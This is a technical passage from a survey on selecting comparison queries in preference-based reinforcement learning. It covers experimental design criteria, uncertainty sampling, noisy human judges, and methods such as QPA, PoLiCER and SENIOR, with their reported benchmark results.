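Suppose the robot's reward depends on speed and thoroughness. So far, three evenly matched pairs have differed by one unit of speed, and one has differed by one unit of thoroughness. Another speed query would multiply the determinant of the information matrix by 4/3, while another thoroughness query would double it. The related G-optimal criterion minimises the largest variance in the estimated reward gap between any pair.

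Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that both criteria consider how wide the confidence interval for a gap is but ignore where it lies. To predict which clip the judge prefers, a reward model needs only the sign of the gap. Take three pairs with estimated gaps of 3 ± 2, 0.3 ± 0.5 and 0.1 ± 0.05. A rule that looks for wide intervals picks the first pair, and a rule that looks for small gaps picks the third, but the signs of both are already clear. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule instead picks the pair with the largest value of

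interval half-width − |estimated gap|.

The three values are −1, 0.2 and −0.05, so the rule selects the second pair, the only one whose sign is still in doubt.

In one constructed case, the greedy rule needs far fewer labels than a G-optimal rule. Suppose that each of d pairs tests a separate feature, and that every gap is 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. A G-optimal rule spreads its labels almost evenly, so it needs about d/ε² of them before the last sign is clear. Under the greedy rule, a pair gets no more labels once its sign is clear, so the total is about d + 1/ε². With 20 features and ε = 0.1, the totals are 2,000 for the G-optimal rule and 120 for the greedy rule, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors that affect both. But 100 of those 120 labels go to the closest pair, which may not matter for what the robot does.

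Zhao and Jun also prove a guarantee for a more elaborate algorithm. In each round it estimates the reward weights, sets aside the pairs whose order is clear and designs the next batch to narrow the intervals of the rest. With any chosen probability short of certainty, it ends with a reward model that orders every pair correctly. Apart from logarithmic factors, the leading term in the number of labels is

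ρ* = min over λ of max over z of [zᵀH(λ)⁻¹z / (true gap of z)²],

where λ is the share of labels that goes to each pair and H(λ) is the resulting information per label. Earlier guarantees covered the worst case, whereas ρ* is small when the actual gaps are wide. It is also close to a limit that no correct algorithm can beat. If no true gap exceeds 2, ρ* is at most 1.2 times the corresponding term in that limit, and if no gap exceeds 4, at most about 7 times.

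The guarantee is too loose to set a practical labelling budget. With 15 features, 100 pairs and a 5% risk of failure, the formula gives more than four million labels for the warm-up phase alone. The version Zhao and Jun tested on synthetic data used 75. The proof also requires the algorithm to repeat all the selected queries at the end, because its confidence intervals do not hold for data selected using earlier answers. The analysis assumes a linear reward and a judge whose errors follow the specified formula exactly.

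The simple greedy rule is the more practical result. On a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot responses, selecting comparisons this way gave more accurate predictions of held-out preferences than random selection or four other rules, averaged over 50 runs. D-optimal selection started well but improved slowly, perhaps because the answers affect it only through the weights p(1 − p). Uncertainty sampling, which picks the smallest estimated gap, started slowly but eventually caught up with the greedy rule. This fits the formula, since the estimated gaps are unreliable early on and the width of the interval is more useful for choosing comparisons.

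### What selection gained in experiments

Uncertainty sampling looked like a clear success in 2021. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark from two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with scripted judges that could make mistakes, skip queries or declare ties. They ran PEBBLE on the four-legged walker ten times with each of several selection rules. One rule drew pairs uniformly at random, and two chose pairs by uncertainty, measured by disagreement or by entropy. A coverage rule chose pairs so that every candidate pair lay close to a selected one, and a hybrid applied this rule to the most uncertain candidates.

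Both uncertainty rules led to better walking than the other selection rules. Coverage-based selection did no better than random pairs and slowed the program down. In a test with 2,000 queries and a judge who could declare ties, the uncertainty rules produced more ties than the other rules but still gave higher returns. Lee and colleagues suggest that uncertain queries are more informative for the reward model even when the answer is a tie. However, these results come from one robot and one learning algorithm, and in the 2017 experiments disagreement sampling did worse than random queries on some tasks.

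A more recent comparison suggests that the benefit depends heavily on how the program estimates uncertainty. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) used recorded behaviour from 12 simulated tasks, in which robots walked, hands twirled pens and agents found their way through mazes. The reward model started with 8 labels and received 60 more, on random pairs or the pairs with the highest information gain out of 150,000. A scripted judge gave the wrong answer about 5–15% of the time. Zhou and Biyik ran each combination 12 times and tested the reward models on 3,000 other pairs.

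They compared five ways of obtaining several plausible reward models. An ensemble trains five separate networks. Dropout trains one network and switches off random parts of it to get different predictions. The Laplace approximation fits a bell-shaped distribution around the trained parameters. Last-layer sampling draws many versions of the network's final layer. The new method, PreferenceEKF, restricts the parameters to a 200-dimensional subspace. After every label, it updates a bell-shaped distribution over that subspace with the extended Kalman filter, a standard tracking algorithm.

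The table gives the advantage of selected queries over random ones, measured by the log-likelihood of the test labels, which is higher when the model predicts them better. The log-likelihood is summarised over all 60 queries and normalised. The p-value is roughly the probability of an advantage at least this large if selection made no difference.

| Source of uncertainty | Advantage of selection | p-value |
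|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Selection helped the ensemble most, but replacing the ensemble with PreferenceEKF helped more. With selected queries, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble. Selection accounted for only about 0.01 of that lead, so PreferenceEKF with random queries would still have scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with selected ones. For someone with an ensemble and a small labelling budget, changing how the reward model learns from each answer may save more labels than choosing the questions carefully.

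The selection rule also mattered. When queries were chosen by disagreement or entropy instead of information gain, the two best methods, PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling, no longer did better than they did with random queries. With disagreement, PreferenceEKF roughly matched or beat the other methods on most tasks, but very poor results on two tasks lowered its average. One used recordings of a person twirling a pen with a robotic hand, and the other was a large maze.

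Selection also gave no advantage with labels from a crowd of real people. No method predicted those labels well, possibly because the annotators had different preferences. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) likewise found little or no gain over random pairs on language models.

Zhou and Biyik then trained policies on the learned rewards, using only the recorded behaviour. These policies all performed similarly, as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. The ensemble's clear gain in prediction therefore did not produce noticeably better behaviour, perhaps because the extra accuracy was on distinctions that did not affect the policy.

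### Poor uncertainty estimates and near-duplicates

Measuring disagreement can miss a reward model's confident errors. If all five networks in an ensemble have learned from the same few labels that faster is better, they may all overrate a fast, careless wipe and hardly disagree about it. Dropout showed this problem in Zhou and Biyik's experiment. Its predictions were worse than the ensemble's, which left more room for improvement, but selecting queries by disagreement did not help. Earlier research had found that dropout approximates uncertainty poorly.

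Labelling in batches can waste labels in a different way. Programs usually select dozens of pairs at once, because people cannot wait for the reward model to refit after every answer. If the program scores each pair separately and takes the highest-scoring ones, the batch may contain many versions of the same question. In the example with speed and thoroughness, the first new thoroughness query doubles the determinant, but an identical second one multiplies it by only 1.5 and a third by 1.33. A program that scored all three separately in advance would count each as doubling it.

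Zhao and Jun built a synthetic test in which this kind of repetition makes uncertainty sampling perform badly. Of the 100 pairs, 60 had wide reward gaps and differed in many ways. The other 40 had narrow gaps and, apart from the gap itself, all differed along the same direction in feature space. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on those 40 and learned little about the other directions. As a result, it left the order of many easy pairs uncertain and did much worse than every other method, including random selection. Zhao and Jun's more elaborate algorithm established the order of the most pairs, both after about 10,000 labels and after 20,000.

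D-optimal selection partly solves the problem of overlap between pairs in a batch, because a program can update H after adding each pair, before anyone has compared the two behaviours. The next pair is then scored only on what it adds to the batch. Coverage-based and hybrid selection are also meant to reduce overlap, but on the four-legged walker in B-Pref neither did as well as selecting by uncertainty alone. Spreading queries out helps only if the measure of distance between pairs reflects what matters for the reward.

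### When the judge makes mistakes

Disagreement sampling has an impressive guarantee when every answer is correct. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) keep the set of all reward functions that agree with every answer so far. They ask only about pairs on which two of the remaining functions make different predictions, so each answer removes part of the set. With probability 1 − δ, the share of pairs on which the learned reward disagrees with the judge falls to ε or less after a number of labels of the order of

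ζ × [d log ζ + log(log(1/ε)/δ)] × log(1/ε).

Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the reward model is, and ζ measures how much disagreement remains as the surviving functions become more accurate. Because the error rate ε appears only inside logarithms, reducing it from 10% to 1% takes about as many additional labels as reducing it from 1% to 0.1%. With random pairs, the standard guarantee requires about ten times as many labels each time the error rate falls by a factor of ten. But for a large neural network, ζ and d may be so large that the bound is a poor guide to how many labels are actually needed.

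A single wrong answer breaks the method because it permanently removes the true reward function from the set. If 5% of answers are wrong, the chance that 100 answers include no mistake is 0.6%. Xie and colleagues therefore assume a maximum share of wrong answers in each batch and keep any reward function that contradicts no more than that share. With a batch of 10 and an assumed maximum of 20%, a function is kept if it contradicts at most two answers. Each batch then removes fewer functions, so learning takes more labels.

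People also make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) showed people pairs of clips of simulated robots and compared their choices with the true reward. The closer the two clips were in true reward, the more often people chose the worse one. Mu and colleagues argue that disagreement sampling tends to select these closely matched pairs, and they give a mathematical reason in Proposition 1.

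Suppose that each model in an ensemble estimates the total reward of both clips with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation c. If the true gap is Δ, the estimated gap is normally distributed around Δ with variance 2c². Each model turns its estimated gap into a predicted preference with the logistic function. No exact formula exists for the variance of those predictions, so the proof uses a standard approximation,

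variance ≈ μ(1 − μ)(1 − 1/t),

where μ = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/t)) and t = √(1 + πc²/4). Since t does not depend on Δ, the variance is highest when the gap is zero and falls as the gap grows. For c = 1, it is 0.063 at a gap of 0, 0.055 at a gap of 1 and 0.011 at a gap of 4. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, so there the same spread of estimated gaps produces the widest spread of predictions.

Errors are probably not independent for clips that look alike. A network that overrates one clip will overrate a near-copy by almost the same amount, so the errors mostly cancel in the estimated gap. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the variance at a gap of zero falls from 0.063 to 0.009, which is less than the variance at a gap of 4 with independent errors. For identical clips, it is zero. The proposition is therefore more convincing for clips that look different but are equally good, such as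 a fast, careless wipe and a slow, incomplete one. People may also find those hard to judge, but for a different reason.

In B-Pref, uncertainty sampling drew more ties than other rules, which supports the prediction. Mu and colleagues measured something similar with a scripted judge that answered at random whenever the returns of the two full attempts differed by less than 30% of the recent average. Between 64% and 76% of the pairs that disagreement sampling selected were too close for this judge. The paper reports no figure for random pairs, so we cannot tell from these numbers alone whether disagreement sampling makes the problem worse.

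### Choosing pairs that people can tell apart

The remedy in S-EPOA starts before anyone gives a label. The robot first practises a range of skills, each with its own code, and earns an artificial reward for making different skills lead to recognisably different behaviour. Once labelling begins, a small network estimates the return of each skill under the current reward model. The program then selects the pairs with the highest value of

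(1 + difference in estimated skill returns) × (1 + disagreement),

with both quantities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A pair with the maximum disagreement but no difference in returns scores 2, as does a pair with the opposite pattern, while a pair with 0.6 on both scores 2.56. The rule gives up some information in exchange for a better chance of a correct answer. But the estimated returns come from the reward model that the labels are meant to correct, so if the model wrongly rates two skills as equal, the rule becomes less likely to compare them.

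The share of pairs that the scripted judge could tell apart rose from 33% to 48% for a running cheetah and from 24% to 46% for a running two-legged robot. On the two four-legged tasks, it rose only from 36% to 38% and from 25% to 29%. In a small test, people gave 20 labels per run, and their choices also matched the true reward more often than they did with three other methods.

Mu and colleagues then compared S-EPOA with SURF, a method that adds artificial labels to PEBBLE. S-EPOA reached a return of 444 with 500 queries, slightly more than the 438 that SURF reached with 1,000. That would halve the number of labels, but the SURF runs had a standard deviation of 96, and most of the study's comparisons used only five runs. The selection rule accounts for only part of the advantage. When Mu and colleagues tested the components separately on the running four-legged robot, practising skills beforehand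 helped significantly even with ordinary disagreement sampling, and the new rule improved the results further. S-EPOA also learned faster even with a judge who never made mistakes, so some of its benefit must come from something other than fewer wrong labels.

Letting judges declare a tie is a much simpler remedy. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues found that agents on the four-legged walker learned more from a judge that declared ties between close clips than from a perfect judge that always picked a winner. They also learned more from a judge that skipped pairs in which neither clip showed much of the desired behaviour. Forcing a choice between two nearly equal clips pushes their scores apart, whereas with a tie the reward model learns to score them similarly. However, the scripted judge knew exactly how close the rewards were. A person may call a tie because the difference is hard to see in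 a two-second clip, and the reward model would then learn that two behaviours are equally good when one is clearly better over a whole attempt.

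## Why ask about what the current policy does?

A selection rule can only choose among stored clips, and in a system like PEBBLE most of these come from earlier versions of the policy. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this is why carefully selected queries often do little better than random ones. A label on behaviour the agent no longer shows may improve the reward model as a whole, but it hardly affects what the agent learns next. They call this mismatch query-policy misalignment and propose to fix it by asking only about the policy's recent behaviour.

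Clips go out of date quickly. On the two-legged walking task, PEBBLE drew its queries from the latest 100 attempts, each 1,000 steps long, and asked a new batch every 20,000 steps. Each time it asked, 80 of the 100 attempts were older than the last refit of the reward model, so only about 4% of random pairs would show two attempts made since that refit.

### Eight labels in a square

Hu and colleagues illustrated the problem with an agent that moves around a square. It starts at (1, 1), should reach (10, 10) as quickly as possible, and can move up to one unit along each axis per step. The scripted judge used the negative distance to the goal as the true reward. PEBBLE received eight labels, one at a time, on clips of five steps. The researchers compared random selection from stored experience, disagreement sampling, and selection from the most recent attempts.

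The first query was random in all three versions. After that, the clips chosen by disagreement or at random from all experience typically lay in parts of the square that the current policy did not visit. The recent clips lay along the policy's current path, and the agent that learned from them did significantly better. Its learned reward differed from the true one but discouraged detours more strongly. This makes sense because a small step sideways hardly changes the distance to the goal, so the true reward only weakly favours going straight.

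The advantage was much less clear in *PB²*, where Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) tested QPA, the full method that Hu and colleagues built around recent queries, on a nearly identical task. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of total reward over five runs, and numbers closer to zero are better.

| Labels | PEBBLE | QPA |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −324 ± 66 | −406 ± 165 |
| 6 | −156 ± 41 | −285 ± 160 |
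| 8 | −196 ± 96 | −235 ± 155 |
| 10 | −165 ± 71 | −112 ± 24 |

With so few runs, no single row is conclusive. But QPA followed the same pattern in a maze, where it was slightly behind PEBBLE with 8 or 12 labels and ahead with 16 or 20. Perhaps the first labels have to establish roughly where the goal is, and a varied set of old clips does that better than several clips of one poor policy. Clip length may also matter. Driss and colleagues used 50-step clips, long enough to cross the square several times, so even an old clip could show the judge a whole route.

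### The QPA algorithm

Query-policy alignment (QPA) changes about 20 lines of PEBBLE's code. It can start with the same exploration phase, and each round after that goes as follows.

1. The agent acts, and the program stores each attempt in the full replay buffer and in a small buffer that keeps only the latest attempts, usually ten.
2. When a labelling session is due, the program draws pairs of 50-step clips at random from the small buffer, and the judge labels them.
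3. The program cuts 20 pairs of shorter clips, 35 to 45 steps long, from each labelled pair and gives them all the original label.
4. It refits a single reward model to these clips and recomputes the reward of every stored step.
5. The agent updates its Q-function, an estimate of the total future reward after taking a given action in a given state. Half of the steps in each training batch come from the full buffer and half from the small one. The policy then moves towards actions with higher estimates.

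Once the labels run out, the agent goes back to learning from the full buffer alone.

The mixed batches matter because the new labels have just improved the reward model on recent behaviour, and a Q-function learned almost entirely from old steps will be poor for that behaviour.

Cutting up the clips assumes that a preference for a whole clip also holds for its parts. This fails if a brief event decided the answer and the shorter clip leaves it out. A cup knocked over in the middle of a 50-step clip appears in every shorter version, since each keeps at least 35 steps. If the cup is knocked over in the last two steps, most of the shorter versions omit the event but keep the label.

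### What the error bound covers

Hu and colleagues support the idea with a short derivation. Let d be the visitation distribution of the current policy, r the true reward and r̂ the learned reward. Let ε be the average size of r − r̂ over the states and actions in d. Write Q for the policy's Q-function under the true reward, Q′ for its exact Q-function under the learned reward, and Q̂ for the agent's estimate of Q′. Let α be the average size of Q′ − Q̂ over d. By the triangle inequality,

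average |Q − Q̂| ≤ average |Q − Q′| + α.

A Q-value is the reward now plus γ times the expected Q-value one step later, where γ is a discount factor below 1. Therefore

Q − Q′ = (r − r̂) + γ × (expected value of Q − Q′ one step later).

Call the average size of the left-hand side D. The reward term contributes at most ε. If the states and actions one step later also follow the distribution d, the other term contributes at most γD. So D ≤ ε + γD, which rearranges to D ≤ ε/(1 − γ), and

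average |Q − Q̂| ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + α.

Policy-aligned queries should reduce ε, and including recent steps in the training batch should reduce α. These tasks usually use a discount factor γ of 0.99, which makes 1/(1 − γ) equal to 100, so an average reward error of 0.01 per step can shift the estimated values by as much as 1.

The assumption about the next step holds for a robot that has settled into a steady gait, but not for a short task in which the robot reaches for a handle and stops. Another problem is that ε includes the arbitrary zero point of the learned reward as error, even in fixed-length tasks, where the zero point does no harm.

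The more important limit is that the bound concerns only the value of the current policy. Suppose the robot always stands still, and the reward model scores standing correctly but gives wiping −5 instead of 6. Then ε is zero, and a good enough Q-function gives the exact value of standing, but the agent still has no reason to try wiping. To improve, an agent has to compare its usual actions with others, and the bound does not limit the errors in the values of those other actions.

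A small ε also doesn't last, because when training moves the policy to a new visitation distribution d′, the average reward error can grow to ε times the largest ratio of d′ to d. A ratio of this kind was 20 in the earlier example of the robot near the edge of the table. Training therefore needs new policy-aligned labels for as long as the policy keeps changing. This is consistent with QPA's results on four-legged robots, where it sometimes learned faster in the early stages than an agent with the true reward, but stopped improving once the labels ended.

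### Results on simulated robots

Hu and colleagues tested QPA on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies walk, run or stand, and on three robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. They compared it with PEBBLE and its artificial-label variant SURF, both using disagreement sampling with three reward networks. A script labelled each comparison by choosing the clip with the higher true reward. The table gives scores out of 1,000 for the first six tasks and success rates in per cent for the last three, with standard deviations from the final evaluations of five runs.

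| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 | 949 ± 22 |
| Walker-run | 100 | 234 ± 147 | 400 ± 144 | 468 ± 153 | 832 ± 22 |
| Cheetah-run | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 462 ± 168 | 653 ± 109 | 812 ± 60 |
| Quadruped-walk | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 458 ± 169 | 670 ± 302 | 925 ± 20 |
| Quadruped-run | 1,000 | 410 ± 114 | 431 ± 94 | 496 ± 139 | 660 ± 129 |
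| Humanoid-stand | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 333 ± 166 | 467 ± 32 | 503 ± 86 |
| Door-unlock | 2,000 | 74 ± 38 | 51 ± 38 | 80 ± 38 | 100 ± 0 |
| Drawer-open | 3,000 | 58 ± 41 | 47 ± 43 | 65 ± 43 | 92 ± 17 |
| Door-open | 3,000 | 80 ± 40 | 50 ± 42 | 84 ± 15 | 100 ± 0 |

On Walker-walk, QPA's lead over PEBBLE is about four times its standard error, and its lead over SURF is about twice its standard error. On the arm tasks, the leads over PEBBLE are far smaller than the variation between runs. But QPA had the highest average in all nine rows and in six more tests with other budgets, and that consistency is better evidence than most of the individual rows.

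Results at different budgets give a rough idea of how many labels QPA saved. On Walker-walk, QPA scored 672 with 60 labels, while PEBBLE scored 571 with 150, a saving of more than 60%. QPA matched PEBBLE on Cheetah-run with 60 labels instead of 100, and did about as well on Quadruped-run with 600 instead of 1,000, so it saved around 40% on both tasks. The saving over SURF was smaller. On Humanoid-stand with 5,000 labels, half the budget in the table, QPA scored only 79 and the other methods scored less.

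The researchers also labelled 100 pairs themselves on Cheetah-run, skipping those they found hard to judge, and QPA again did notably better than PEBBLE. Agents trained on their labels ran more naturally than agents trained on the scripted judge's labels. The script scored only forward speed, so it ranked a cheetah sliding forward on its back above one standing still, and agents trained on its labels sometimes rolled over.

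### How much comes from the queries

QPA changes the queries, the training batches and the use of each label, so its overall lead does not measure the value of recent queries alone. Hu and colleagues added the changes to PEBBLE one at a time. Recent queries helped, but the best results came from combining them with the mixed training batches. Cutting up the clips helped on most tasks but not all. On some tasks, the mixed batches helped slightly even with PEBBLE's usual queries.

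The cleanest test changed only the queries, on Walker-walk, Walker-run and Cheetah-run. The researchers calculated how likely the current policy was to take the actions in each queried clip. The likelihood was low for PEBBLE's usual queries and much higher for recent ones. That increase was almost inevitable, but the agents also performed considerably better, which is evidence for the diagnosis. Recent queries also helped MRN (Meta-Reward-Net), a method that adjusts the reward model based on how well the resulting Q-function agrees with the labels.

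Driss and colleagues got more mixed results when they removed recent-only sampling from their own method, PB². It remained competitive without this sampling on some of the three walking and running tasks. PB² trains three agents and rewards two of them for behaving distinctively as long as they still score well. Its stored clips are therefore probably more varied than a single agent's, which may make their age matter less.

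### Exploring with actions and exploring with queries

Hu and colleagues tested whether showing the judge only what the agent does now keeps the agent from learning about better behaviour. They drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the full replay buffer and the rest from recent attempts, and performance on the walking and running tasks fell. They concluded that searching old experience for high-reward behaviour wastes labels, because it finds such behaviour only by chance.

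This is good evidence against asking people to label old clips from the buffer. But those clips showed what earlier, mostly weaker policies had already done, so the test does not establish whether labels on behaviour the agent has never tried would be worth collecting.

Hu and colleagues argue that the agent should explore through its actions. Their learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, gives the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably. If the robot tries a new way of wiping, the attempt goes straight into the small buffer, where the judge may see it at the next session. When the researchers removed the bonus, performance fell. That supports exploring through actions, but it doesn't show that exploring through queries is useless, since an agent without the bonus may also learn poorly from the true reward.

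*Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) supports including some exploration in the queries. Zhu and colleagues found that reward models are reliable on behaviour similar to the labelled data but less reliable on the unfamiliar behaviour that the agent tries next. Their method sends the agent into rarely visited situations close to its current behaviour, and mixes familiar and unfamiliar clips in the queries. On continuous-control tasks, it used labels more efficiently than the methods they compared it with. This is compatible with the mixing test, because Zhu and colleagues add new behaviour near the current policy, while Hu and colleagues added old behaviour that was often far from it.

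Even within QPA, using only the most recent clips is not always best. With very few attempts in the buffer, the two clips in a pair are likely to resemble each other, so the person's answer is less informative. Hu and colleagues tried buffers of 5, 10 and 50 attempts and generally recommend 10, though they used 30 or 60 for the arm tasks. A buffer of 50 brought no improvement on Quadruped-run, probably because it held too much outdated behaviour.

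The benchmark tasks also suit a method that looks only at recent behaviour. In the walking and running tasks, the true reward rises with forward speed, often combined with upright posture, so a slightly better gait usually exists close to the current one. Many small improvements can bring the agent most of the way to a good gait. Other tasks require a large change in behaviour. In the maze of Driss and colleagues, for example, the QPA agent was still in a poor region after 20 labels.

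### When recent clips look alike

The scripted judge in Hu and colleagues' experiments could detect any difference in reward, however small. Driss and colleagues repeated several of the walking and running tasks with a judge that answered at random when two clips had similar returns. On Walker-walk, when the judge guessed if the returns differed by less than 10% of the larger one, PB² reached about 750 over ten runs, compared with roughly 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. When the judge made no mistakes, PB² and QPA performed about equally well.

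QPA's lead over PEBBLE was only about 50 points with the less discerning judge, compared with 414 in Hu and colleagues' own experiment with the same number of labels. The two studies may differ in other ways, but the lead was probably smaller because both clips in a QPA query come from nearly the same policy, so their rewards are often too close for the judge to tell apart. The more narrowly a program restricts queries to current behaviour, the more it depends on a judge who notices small differences.

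*DAPPER* (2025) trains a policy to convergence in every round, stores it, and pairs its behaviour with that of an earlier policy. Training encourages each new policy to differ from the old ones. A classifier estimates how easily a judge could tell two policies apart, and earlier policies that are easier to distinguish from the new one are more likely to be chosen for the pair. A judge might then compare the new policy's careful wiping with an earlier policy's careless wiping instead of with an almost identical attempt. The label stays relevant to current behaviour, but it gives little information about which of two small refinements is better.

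### Selecting by likelihood and resetting the agent

A clip's age is only a proxy for its relevance. An old clip may show something the policy still does, and a clip from an hour ago may be outdated if the policy has just changed sharply. *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces PoLiCER, a method that selects clips by their likelihood under the current policy.

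The usual way to calculate the likelihood of a clip is to add up the logarithm of the probability that the current policy gives to each action in it,

Σ log π(action | state).

Suppose a clip shows the robot wiping the left half of the table yesterday, and the robot still moves its arm the same way today. The sum is high, so the clip remains a candidate, although a buffer of ten attempts would have discarded it. However, the sum doesn't include the probability that the policy reaches the clip's first state. A clip from a corner the robot no longer visits could therefore score highly if the policy would still take the same actions there.

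Heo and colleagues also note that policy-aligned queries can give guidance that is too local. The model can then overfit to the early labels, which leads the agent to overestimate the value of some behaviour. PoLiCER uses the Q-function's outputs to decide when to reset the reward model and its Q-function. A reset network can learn from the labels again without carrying over what it learned when there were only a few. In Wolf and colleagues' language-model experiments, restarting the policy was also more reliable than continuing to train it.

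Heo and colleagues report that PoLiCER consistently outperforms existing methods on walking and robot-arm tasks. Both QPA and PoLiCER favour current behaviour, but only PoLiCER can recover when early labels have misled the agent. PoLiCER changes both the queries and the training, so its better overall results are not in themselves evidence that selecting behaviour by likelihood works better than selecting it by age.

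### SENIOR: movement instead of recency

In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) work with robot arms and instead draw pairs from the whole replay buffer. They worry that uncertain pairs often include a clip in which the arm hardly moves, which is hard to judge and contributes little to learning. For each clip, the program estimates how densely the positions of the robot's hand cluster. It keeps the 30% of candidate pairs with the least clustering, and therefore the most movement. From these it selects the pairs whose two clips differ most in their main direction of movement.

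The direction is the first principal component of the positions, the line along which they vary most. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two clips' directions, v₀ · v₁, and the program prioritises pairs with low scores. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so unless the program fixes it, two clips of the same movement can score −1 instead of 1 and be treated as opposites.

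SENIOR also changes how the agent explores. It gives a bonus for hand positions that are common in the labelled data but that the agent has rarely visited. The bonus is proportional to

density of the position in labelled clips / density in the agent's experience,

rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and its weight shrinks during training. This directs the agent towards situations that people have already judged, whereas QPA directs the judge towards situations that the agent has already reached.

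Ni and colleagues compared the methods on six Meta-World tasks, using a scripted judge. The table shows the average success rate over five runs after a million steps. Here SENIOR is built on PEBBLE, as QPA is.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | QPA | SENIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door lock | 250 | 82% | 90% | 92% |
| Window close | 250 | 60% | 26% | 98% |
| Handle press | 250 | 42% | 80% | 94% |
| Window open | 250 | 20% | 36% | 68% |
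| Door open | 1,000 | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Door unlock | 1,000 | 52% | 28% | 84% |
| Average | | 53% | 53% | 86% |

On average, QPA did no better than PEBBLE. It was ahead on three tasks and well behind on two. Success rates on such tasks vary so much between runs that the individual gaps are unreliable, but the average does not show the advantage QPA had on walking tasks. Hu and colleagues allowed two to three times as many labels for opening and unlocking the door, and even then QPA's lead over PEBBLE was small.

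SENIOR's 33-point lead is harder to attribute to chance, but part of it comes from the exploration bonus. Ni and colleagues tested the query rule and the exploration bonus separately in a version built on MRN. Each alone did better than plain MRN, and the two together did best, averaging 97% compared with 54% for MRN alone. Most of the benefit on the door lock came from the query rule, while the exploration bonus was more useful on the handle press.

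These results show that queries can be useful without being recent, at least on robot-arm tasks where movement is a good sign of relevance. Ni and colleagues did not try the movement rule on recent clips alone, so the two ideas may work better together. The rule would be a poor choice for a task such as Humanoid-stand, where the goal is to stay almost still. Because a program gave all the labels, the experiments do not test whether people find the selected pairs easier to compare.

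Ni and colleagues also transferred policies from simulation to a physical arm that had to open and close a door and a box. They tried the best policy from each method's runs 20 times on each task. The MRN version of SENIOR succeeded in 84% of attempts, plain MRN in 50%, QPA in 49% and PEBBLE in 34%. The same QPA policies had succeeded more than 90% of the time in simulation. The gap was widest for opening the door, where QPA succeeded every time in simulation but in only 30% of attempts on the real arm.

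## How can queries be aimed at finding the best behaviour?

Recency, likelihood and movement are indirect signs that a label will be useful. A program can also choose queries directly from each behaviour's estimated reward and the likely error in that estimate. A selection rule can use both to identify the behaviours that could still turn out to be the best, and request labels for those.

### Four behaviours, one query

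Suppose a reward model has scored four behaviours, with independent, normally distributed errors. The last two columns follow from the first two.

| Behaviour | Estimated reward | Standard deviation | Estimate plus two standard deviations | Chance of being the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 56% |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 42% |
| C | −2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2% |
| D | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | almost 0 |

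Disagreement sampling compares C with D because the predicted preference for that pair has the highest standard deviation of the six pairs, 0.19, compared with 0.12 for A and B. But C has only about a 2% chance of beating A. Even if the judge prefers C to D, the estimate for C rises only to about −0.6 under the Bradley-Terry model, so the robot should still choose A.

A ranks first, and comparing it with B is the only query that can change this with a single answer. If the judge prefers B, B's estimate rises to 1.02 and A's falls to 0.995.

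### Greedy sampling and optimism

Greedy sampling uses the estimated reward and ignores the uncertainty:

1. Fit the reward model to all the labels so far.
2. Train the policy that is best under that model.
3. Show the judge two attempts by this policy.

If the policy always does A, both clips show A and the label is wasted. But policies usually keep some randomness, and KL regularisation can make the useful comparison common, as it did with the two kinds of wiping. With β = 1 and a starting policy that uses all four behaviours equally, a third of random pairs compare A with B.

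This works because B's estimate is close to A's. Suppose B instead had an estimate of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and so a 7% chance of beating A. With β = 0.25, only about one in 200 random pairs would compare the two. In some settings the randomness from KL regularisation is provably enough, but the greedy rule itself does not direct queries towards underrated behaviour.

Optimism adds a bonus for uncertainty. The sum of estimate and bonus is called an upper confidence bound:

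1. For each behaviour, add k standard deviations to the estimated reward.
2. Take the behaviour with the highest total.
3. Compare it with the runner-up.

With k = 2, the rule compares B with A. It would also pick B in the harder case, where B's bound is 1.5. However, the result depends heavily on k. C's bound passes A's when k exceeds 2.14 and B's when k exceeds 2.9, so with k = 3 the rule compares C with B. Guarantees for optimistic rules often need wide bounds, because the bounds must hold for every behaviour at once. A value of k large enough for the guarantee to hold can therefore make the rule use labels on behaviour that is almost certainly bad.

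A robot has far too many possible policies to list in a table. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this is a serious obstacle for optimism. Assume that the reward is linear in known features, with estimated weights θ̂, and write φ(π) for the total features that policy π is expected to collect. Let V be the sum of xxᵀ over the labelled pairs, where x is the difference in features, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The optimistic policy maximises

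θ̂ · φ(π) + b × √[(φ(π) − φ(π′))ᵀ V⁻¹ (φ(π) − φ(π′))],

where π′ is the policy it will be compared with and b sets the size of the bonus.

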